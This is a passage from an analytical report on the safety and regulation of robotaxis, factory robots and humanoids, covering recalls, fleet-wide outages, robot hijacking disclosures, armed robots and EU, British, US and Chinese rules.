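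Insurers have reached similar conclusions from their own records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for drivers generally. Compared with newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Insurers can use such figures to set prices, at least in cities where the cars already drive.

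### When a recall does not fix the fault

A software recall can be very quick because the company sends an update to every car and nobody has to visit a garage, but it only helps if the update works. Waymo said it had finished correcting its cars' behaviour around school buses on November 17, 2025, after robotaxis in Atlanta and Austin had passed stopped buses whose red lights were flashing. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

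Closed roads have also been a problem. CBS News reported that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June 2026 after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said three cars had entered restricted construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then issued two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, while another report gave 3,871.

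The freeway ban is a narrow and useful precaution. California barred the cars from freeways before anyone had reported an injury from the closed-lane fault, but let the city service continue. Waymo's favourable statistics exclude freeways, so they could not show whether the cars were safe there. They are a good reason to let the cars keep driving in cities, but a regulator needs separate evidence for roads where traffic travels at 65 miles an hour.

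### Factory robots and humanoids

Factories have a much longer record. In 1979 a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan killed Robert Williams, a worker who had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, later found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. More than 4,500 American workers died on the job in each of those years. The count may be low, because Layne searched written descriptions of accidents for words such as "robot". It also doesn't measure the risk per robot or per hour of work.

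Most of the deaths involved robots fixed in one place that struck someone while moving under their own power. Many of the victims were doing maintenance. A fence works well while everybody stays outside it, so the danger comes when a technician has to go in. The usual remedy is to cut the power and lock the switch first, which takes some production time but still lets the factory use robots.

Serious injuries are more common. Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe-injury reports to the American workplace regulator. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile ones mostly broke legs and feet. Robots can also change the work around them. In a study of Amazon warehouses, Burtch and colleagues found about 40 percent fewer severe injuries at sites with robots but 77 percent more minor ones, possibly because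 people there did faster and more repetitive tasks, a problem that fences and emergency stops do not address.

A humanoid robot is harder to stop safely than a factory arm. When a factory arm loses power, brakes hold its joints in place. A two-legged robot stays upright by constantly shifting its weight, so it falls if it loses power and topples if its joints lock. The top of a rigid 1.7-metre pole hits the ground at about 25 kilometres per hour when the pole topples. A humanoid may crumple and fall more slowly, but it can weigh as much as an adult and might land on the person who pressed the stop button.

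Engineers can program a legged robot to kneel or sit before switching off, or to stand still with the power on. Both solutions need working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of these may be the reason someone wanted to stop the robot. The manufacturer therefore has to show that the balancing system will keep working when other parts fail, which is harder than fitting brakes to a robot arm.

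International standards do not yet fully cover robots that fall over when turned off because they must actively keep their balance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025, and it has had a standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, since 2014, but neither was written mainly for balancing robots. In 2025 an ISO group was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots of this kind. Meanwhile, companies could put humanoids in areas that people did not enter, as one warehouse in Georgia did with Digit, a robot that carries plastic bins.

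A warehouse loses little by keeping its robots away from people. The robots still do their work, and engineers can record every fall without anyone standing underneath. A robot that helps an old man out of bed cannot be kept away from him, so the case for requiring evidence of safety before sale is stronger for home robots. Outsiders may know little about the danger before a robot is sold. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, a former head of product safety at the humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a skull. Figure denied this and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

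### How much proof the law demands before sale

The European Union generally wants evidence before a machine reaches the market. Its Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks before selling it. The assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from "self-evolving behaviour", according to the rules as quoted by IBF Solutions, a firm that advises machine builders. For most machines, manufacturers can do the assessment themselves.

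Six categories need an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. They include safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. One example could be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when they approach. The law does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the term might cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also the far more common ones that learn during development and then stay fixed. On the narrower reading, most AI safety systems would not need an outside assessor.

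The EU's AI Act would have added its own duties for high-risk AI in machinery, but in July 2026 lawmakers decided to apply the requirements through the Machinery Regulation instead. The European Commission must write the AI Act's requirements into that regulation in time for them to apply from August 2, 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for high-risk AI in products that remain directly under the Act, and December 2, 2027 for separate systems used in areas such as hiring. Robot makers will therefore have about eighteen months under the new Machinery Regulation before the AI requirements apply.

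Article 2 of the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Machinery Regulation also excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police use. A company that sells a four-legged robot to a factory must therefore follow European safety rules that do not apply to an armed model built for an army. Thierer and the campaigners would expect the reverse, but the EU's powers are limited here because member states have kept defence largely to themselves. If the army's model is later used in a factory, the civilian rules apply.

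Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a vehicle legally counts as self-driving. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

Careful and competent drivers are safer than average, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose bad drivers account for half of all crashes but only a tenth of all miles (both figures are invented). Careful and competent drivers then have half the crashes over nine tenths of the miles, so their crash rate is about 44 percent below average. With those figures, RAND's car that is 10 percent safer than average would fail Britain's test, while a car with a crash rate 68 percent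 below average would pass.

The British standard is fairer to pedestrians but harder to check. Police record who was drunk in a crash, but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) identifies a similar problem with any rule that a car must be safer than a human, because somebody has to decide whether it will be before releasing it. The paper also notes that a credible target should consider who bears the risk, for instance whether it shifts towards pedestrians. British officials will have to combine crash records with simulations, track tests and an audit of how the company manages safety.

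American federal law requires much less in advance. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not the software's driving decisions. NHTSA can investigate and require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states go further. California, for example, requires permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. The federal workplace regulator has no standard specifically for robots, though employers must guard dangerous machinery and control its power during maintenance.

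| Rules | Does anyone have to show safety first? |
|---|---|
| EU machinery law | Yes, usually by the manufacturer's own assessment, with an outside check for six categories |
| EU AI Act | Yes for high-risk systems, once the delayed dates arrive; military systems are exempt |
| British law on self-driving vehicles | Yes, to the government |
| US federal law on vehicles | Only compliance with equipment standards, which the manufacturer certifies itself |
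| California's rules on driverless cars | Yes, to obtain a permit |
| US workplace rules for robots | No approval before sale, but employers must protect workers |

None of these systems meets Thierer's 2016 definition of precaution, which requires proof that a machine will never hurt anyone. The stricter ones require the maker to show that it has reduced the danger to an acceptable level, much as Sachs proposed, and they allow limited trials. How burdensome they are depends largely on how long approval takes, so a three-month check of a humanoid's balance is far less burdensome than RAND's twenty-year wait.

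### The European Parliament's resolution of 2017

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, by 396 votes to 123. An attached code of conduct for robotics engineers said that research should follow the precautionary principle. Under the code, engineers should anticipate how their work might affect safety and take precautions in proportion to the protection needed, "while encouraging progress for the benefit of society and the environment".

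The resolution applies a mild version of the precautionary principle, closer to the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread Statement. It called real-life testing essential for identifying risks and asked for common criteria for choosing test sites, in line with the principle. A related model licence asked designers to build in obvious ways to switch a robot off. It was written before companies began selling robots that have to balance, which can fall when switched off.

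The resolution had no legal force over manufacturers, and the code was voluntary. Most of the attention went to another proposal, that the most sophisticated robots might one day be given legal status as "electronic persons" so that they could be held responsible for damage. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission did not take up the idea. The resolution's less famous suggestions, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, would do more to help people injured by robots.

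The resolution probably had little direct effect. The Machinery Regulation is a better example of its approach, because it turns the general advice to anticipate danger into a duty that an inspector can check. But the resolution shows that European lawmakers saw no contradiction between precaution and testing robots on the street.

### People who did not agree to the risk

A robotaxi passenger chooses to ride and the company keeps the fare, but a cyclist beside the car bears part of the risk. Some people object to exposing people to this risk without their consent, even if the cars reduce injuries overall.

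If the objection required everyone exposed to a risk to agree to it, it would also rule out human drivers, since cyclists don't agree to the risk from drunk drivers. If a safer robotaxi would have replaced a drunk driver, keeping it off the road leaves a cyclist with a larger risk that he didn't agree to either.

The objection is stronger when a new machine moves the danger from one group to another. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that society might reject self-driving cars that reduced deaths among people in vehicles but increased them among cyclists, even if fewer people died in total. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, shifts the discussion from dramatic choices about whom a car should hit to the ordinary management of crash risk. A car that gives a lorry more room may pass closer to a bicycle, and it does this thousands of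 times a day without crashing.

The evidence on cyclists is encouraging but incomplete. Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, 86 percent fewer than the 65 human drivers would have had. Teoh and colleagues found only three cyclist crashes in their smaller sample, too few to tell whether the rate was well below the human rate or more than three times as high. Regulators could require every operator to publish separate results for cyclists and pedestrians, and restrict a service that made either group less safe even if its overall results were good.

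People can also consent through elected governments, though this has sometimes worked poorly in practice. In August 2023 California's utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to offer paid driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian less than two months later. A local trial would have a better claim to public consent if the city could set its conditions and end it.

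People who are hurt should not have to prove which part of the software failed. Under British law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle generally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, treat software as a product and make it easier for victims to prove a defect in complicated cases. Compensating victims does not mean they consented to the risk, but it keeps the company from leaving them to pay for its experiment.

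Even when someone has bought or accepted a robot, not everyone exposed to it has freely consented to the risk. A father can agree to keep a humanoid in the house, but his two-year-old cannot, and a warehouse worker may have to choose between working beside one and losing her job. Requiring fall tests before a robot goes on sale protects them better than a warning in the manual.

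## Whether civilian robots could cause catastrophic harm

Insurance and recalls can deal with a robot that injures one person, but they would be much less useful if thousands of robots caused harm within the same hour. This could happen if every machine in a fleet had the same fault, or if someone hijacked the machines or fitted them with weapons. Robots that could cause harm on this scale would have one of the features that justify precaution for weapons.

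### When a whole fleet stops

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped at once in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and said the company had over 1,000 cars in the city. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to Reuters (2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

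凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributes the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan to a lost connection with the company's servers. Each car then followed its safety routine and stopped where it was. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but on an elevated ring road other drivers ran into the back of some of the stationary cars. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

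San Francisco had a similar failure in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic signals. Gioino reports that Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 cars blocked roads and obstructed emergency vehicles, and that emergency workers had to move some of the cars. Waymo later changed the software.

Nobody is known to have died because of either stoppage. But in San Francisco an emergency caused the cars to fail. A major earthquake could cut the power and the phone network across a city just when ambulances needed the roads. If a fleet of cars stopped and blocked the ambulances, people could die even though the cars never hit anyone.

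### How many people could one fault kill?

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Many more privately owned cars have the same model of computer. Tesla's older driving computer is in roughly 4 million cars, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, which cites the website Electrek.

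Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists shipment counts from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. An industry report cited in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) gives a higher figure. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, including over 8,600 from one Chinese company, AgiBot. By comparison, Americans had registered about 800,000 drones with the Federal Aviation Administration by late 2024.

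The deaths from a fault that hits a whole fleet at once can be estimated as:

*N* × *m* × *k*

Here *N* is the number of machines with the fault, *m* is the share of them moving near people at that moment, and *k* is the average number of deaths each moving machine causes. For cars, the table below sets *k* at 0.1, which is about the chance that a pedestrian dies when a car hits them at 23 miles an hour. This amounts to assuming that every moving car hits somebody at that speed and that nobody stops a car in time. The values of *m* and *k* for humanoids and drones are guesses, meant to be on the high side.

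| Fleet | *N* | *m* | *k* | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, October 2026 | 4,000 | 75% | 0.1 | 300 |
| Waymo, planned for the end of 2027 | 20,000 | 75% | 0.1 | 1,500 |
| Teslas with the older computer, at rush hour | 4,000,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 40,000 |
| Humanoids from one maker | 10,000 | 50% | 0.01 | 50 |
| All registered American drones, falling | 800,000 | 1% | 0.001 | 8 |

The death toll in the first row is comparable to that of a large airliner crash. It would be a national disaster, but far short of the million deaths that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe. The deaths would also be spread over many cities, since Waymo operates in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Many of the cars would be empty, since nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty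 Miles Are Piling Up*).

The Tesla figure is about equal to the number of people who die on American roads in a year, but it is the least realistic of the five. Those cars have drivers who can brake, and if they stopped nine cars out of ten, the total would fall to 4,000. The cars also don't all run the same version of the software, and many owners never let it steer.

Actual faults have been far milder than the table assumes, because a fault usually needs something to trigger it. Waymo's June 2026 recall over construction zones covered nearly 3,900 cars with the same flaw and followed at least 13 known incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). That is about one known incident for every 300 cars, over weeks rather than in a single minute.

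On the same assumptions, a fault would kill a million people only if it affected about 13 million robotaxis. To have that many, Waymo would have to reach its target of 20,000 cars and then grow fivefold about four more times. A catastrophe from a shared fault is therefore not a present danger, because fleets are too small, but companies are trying to expand them.

### What researchers have hijacked

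Unlike a random fault, a hijacker can choose the time and place of an attack. If hijackers steered Waymo's cars into crowds and each car killed one person, the present fleet could kill 3,000 people, about as many as died on September 11, 2001, and the planned fleet could kill 15,000. No researcher has publicly shown that this is possible with a robotaxi fleet. In 2015, however, two researchers took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had a human driver, so the danger came from its internet connection rather than from autonomy.

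Researchers have repeatedly gained control of smaller robots. In February 2026 a developer found that he could operate about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners made by the Chinese drone company DJI and watch through their cameras, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026). DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI fixed the flaw and promised the developer $30,000. In October another manufacturer was found to have left all 68,000 of its small robots open to remote takeover, according to TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026).

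A hijacked robot lawnmower could injure people with its blades, while a hijacked vacuum cleaner mostly threatens privacy. *Tondeuse robot piratée* (Clubic, 2026) describes a weakness shared by every robot mower sold by Yarbo, which exposed several thousand machines. Two months later, researchers reported 14 flaws at another mower company, Mammotion, some of which allowed remote control (Olivier, 2026, *Des tondeuses Mammotion pouvaient être piratées à distance*).

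The humanoid cases are more worrying because the hijack can spread. In September 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in four models made by Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs and humanoids. An infected robot could find and take over others within wireless range without anyone's help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the models. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. After they went public, it said it had completed most of the fixes.

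Eleven months later another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, hijacked one of the same humanoids by a different route. He could have turned off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that the attack could also spread from robot to robot, although Laflamme tried it on only two. Unitree cooperated well this time and repaired its servers within about two months. The flaws inside the robot take longer to fix, and The Hacker News could not confirm which software versions were safe (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

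Unitree's updates have been a weak point too. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an official US record, reports that an outsider could alter an update and the robot would still accept it. The problem appeared to affect every product the company was selling in February 2026. This kind of flaw is especially serious because companies also use updates to fix other flaws.

Security varies greatly between manufacturers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) compares six robot dogs and notes that people in the field widely treat Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark. This variation suggests that better protection is feasible and that regulators could require it without banning anything.

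Software that hijacks robots can copy itself from one to the next, as a virus does, but it cannot make more robots. An attack that reached every humanoid in the world would still control only tens of thousands of robots, most of them in China. By Taleb's test, the harm is therefore systemic within a fleet but cannot grow beyond it. An attack through a company's servers could reach the whole fleet within minutes, whereas one that spreads over short-range radio would stop wherever the next robot was out of range.

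### Civilian drones and robots with guns

Small drones have the longest record as weapons of any civilian robot. Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, soldiers on both sides used DJI's camera drones to find targets and drop explosives. DJI suspended sales in both countries that April, but resellers kept supplying the drones.

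In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers publicly pledged that "we will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" and that they would not help others do so. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists Unitree as one of the six. The signatories were worried about people attaching makeshift weapons to robots they had bought, and asked lawmakers to act. They did not object to weapons that governments already used for defence or policing.

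The pledge binds only those who signed it. Ghost Robotics, an American rival that sells robot dogs to armed forces, did not sign, and a gun company had displayed a Ghost Robotics robot with a rifle the year before. Within two months of the pledge, Michigan Tech (2022) noted a video from another Chinese company of a drone delivering a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. A signatory also loses most of its control over a robot once it sells it, as DJI found with its drones.

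Still, anyone planning mass murder seems to have little reason to choose a walking robot. Unitree's humanoid costs about $20,000, enough to buy 200 of the $100 drones in Aguirre's estimate, each faster and harder to stop. The catastrophic risk from arming civilian robots comes mainly from drones, which could form swarms like those armies are trying to build.

### Police robots

Police forces can arm robots openly. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five officers, and the police then killed him with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. An officer controlled the robot remotely throughout. In November 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let the police use robots for deadly force in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests.

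An armed police robot will not cause mass death. The objections to it are about state power and accountability. It lets an officer kill without being in danger, which removes the usual justification of self-defence, though in Dallas the gunman was still threatening others. The San Francisco vote took place because a 2021 Californian law requires police to get approval from elected officials for military equipment, including robots. The law does not prevent police from using robots for bomb disposal.

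American law on armed robots has gaps. A 2018 federal law bans flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, and violators can be fined up to $25,000. There appears to be no equivalent federal law for robots that walk or roll, although ordinary laws on guns, explosives and assault apply to whoever uses one. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators proposed a ban on armed robots, with exceptions for the military and police bomb squads. Boston Dynamics supported the proposal.

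A law against weapon mounts would stop companies from selling armed robots and police from quietly acquiring them. It would also let prosecutors bring charges before anyone got hurt. It would not stop a criminal from attaching a weapon himself. Such a law would be hard to apply to drones, because a drone that can release a parcel can also release a grenade. For drones, it might be better to regulate quantity by making sellers report any order for a thousand drones, which would barely affect a farmer who wants a crop sprayer.

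### Short batteries and locked doors

Sceptics have good reasons to think the worry is overblown. A Unitree humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge and can't easily get through a locked door, and an adult can avoid it by going upstairs or walking away. Robotaxis keep to areas that their companies have mapped, and police can block a road. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a summary of recent security warnings, concludes that the practical risk to most British households is small today.

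Of the limits on the harm civilian robots could cause, their small number is disappearing fastest. IDC counted more than five times as many humanoid shipments as a year earlier, and Waymo wants to quintuple its fleet in little over a year. Production is also concentrated. According to ChinaTechNews, AgiBot and Unitree control about three-quarters of the humanoid market, though IDC's figures suggest AgiBot's share is only about 35 percent. Either way, a single flaw could affect a large part of the world's supply.

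Battery life is becoming less of a limit too, at least in factories. In 2025 the Chinese company UBTech demonstrated a humanoid that changes its own battery in a few minutes, though a hijacked robot would still need a supply of charged batteries.

How well people can defend themselves against robots is the hardest limit on harm to predict. Locked doors will stop fewer robots as robots get better at using their hands, and people who own a helpful robot will let it inside anyway. But a robot's weight and speed also limit the harm it can do, and better software won't raise that limit much. For example, learning to cook doesn't make a 90-pound humanoid more able to kill a hundred people.

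### Restricting one feature at a time

Since the danger depends so much on a few features, regulators can often regulate only those features. California's order barring Waymo from freeways is a good model. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the order covers testing as well as rides and will last until Waymo proves that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order puts the burden of proof on the company, as the Wingspread statement recommends, but only for one kind of road. Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

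China's response to the Wuhan stoppage was much broader. A few weeks later, Gioino writes, Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, so companies that had nothing to do with the failure could not add cars or enter new cities. It resumed issuing permits in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). A pause of about three months is a small burden. But the main purpose of a moratorium is to give officials time to learn, and outsiders can't tell whether they did because the cause of the stoppage is still unpublished.

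Four narrower measures would help against different dangers:

| Measure | Helps most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A stop function that works without a network | Hijacking and lost connections | Stopping can itself be dangerous |
| Staged updates | A faulty update | Slows urgent repairs |
| Limits on arming | Armed robots on open sale or in police hands | Little effect on criminals or armies |
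| Import restrictions | A foreign government misusing a company's robots | No help with flaws in domestic robots |

A **local stop function** needs its own circuit so that someone beside the machine can shut it down even if a hijacker controls its software. A car should also get out of traffic before it stops, as the Wuhan case shows. A draft Chinese standard, as described by 凤凰网, would require cars to do this on their own when the connection fails or remote staff can't help. A remote stop button for a whole fleet is riskier, because a hijacker could press it too.

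**Staged updates** reduce *N* in the formula. Suppose Waymo had 20,000 cars and sent each update to 1 percent of them first. A fault that appeared immediately would reach only 200 cars, and the worst case would fall from 1,500 deaths to 15. The other 19,800 cars would get the update later, which matters when it repairs something dangerous, so regulators could allow a faster schedule for urgent repairs. Staging might not catch a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a citywide power cut, because the first 200 cars may never encounter them.

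Staging also assumes that the update comes from the manufacturer. Robots should reject any update that the company has not digitally signed, and one stolen password should not give access to a company's machines in every city. For new cars, the EU already requires approval of the manufacturer's cybersecurity and update systems, and from December 2027 its Cyber Resilience Act is due to require security updates for most other connected products. A deadline for fixing security flaws would also help. A researcher reported a flaw in Shark robot vacuums in March 2026, and it was still unfixed in July, according to *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026).

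Regulators could go further and limit how many machines share a model. If each half of a fleet ran independently written software, a fault in one program could affect only half the cars. But two programs would need twice the testing, and each would build up its safety record half as fast. That is a serious drawback because robotaxis haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they reduce deaths. The limit seems excessive for a few thousand cars but would be easier to defend for millions, so regulators could demand more evidence as a fleet grows.

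**Import restrictions** are the broadest of the four, because they keep out the whole robot. The United States has barred Chinese driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year, and in December 2025 it stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, though it later exempted some. A government that could give orders to a manufacturer might also be able to give orders to its robots, and this worry has some basis for humanoids. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a Unitree humanoid sent data from its sensors to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its owner.

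But a manufacturer's nationality is a poor guide to the security of its robots. Shark is an American brand, and the cars that blocked San Francisco's streets were American too. Chinese companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026), so a general import ban would leave other countries with hardly any. A ban makes more sense for police stations, military bases and power plants, where a few hijacked robots could do unusually serious harm. Elsewhere, a country could require every robot to pass the same security test and to work without a connection to its manufacturer. These rules would also protect owners from careless engineering by American companies.
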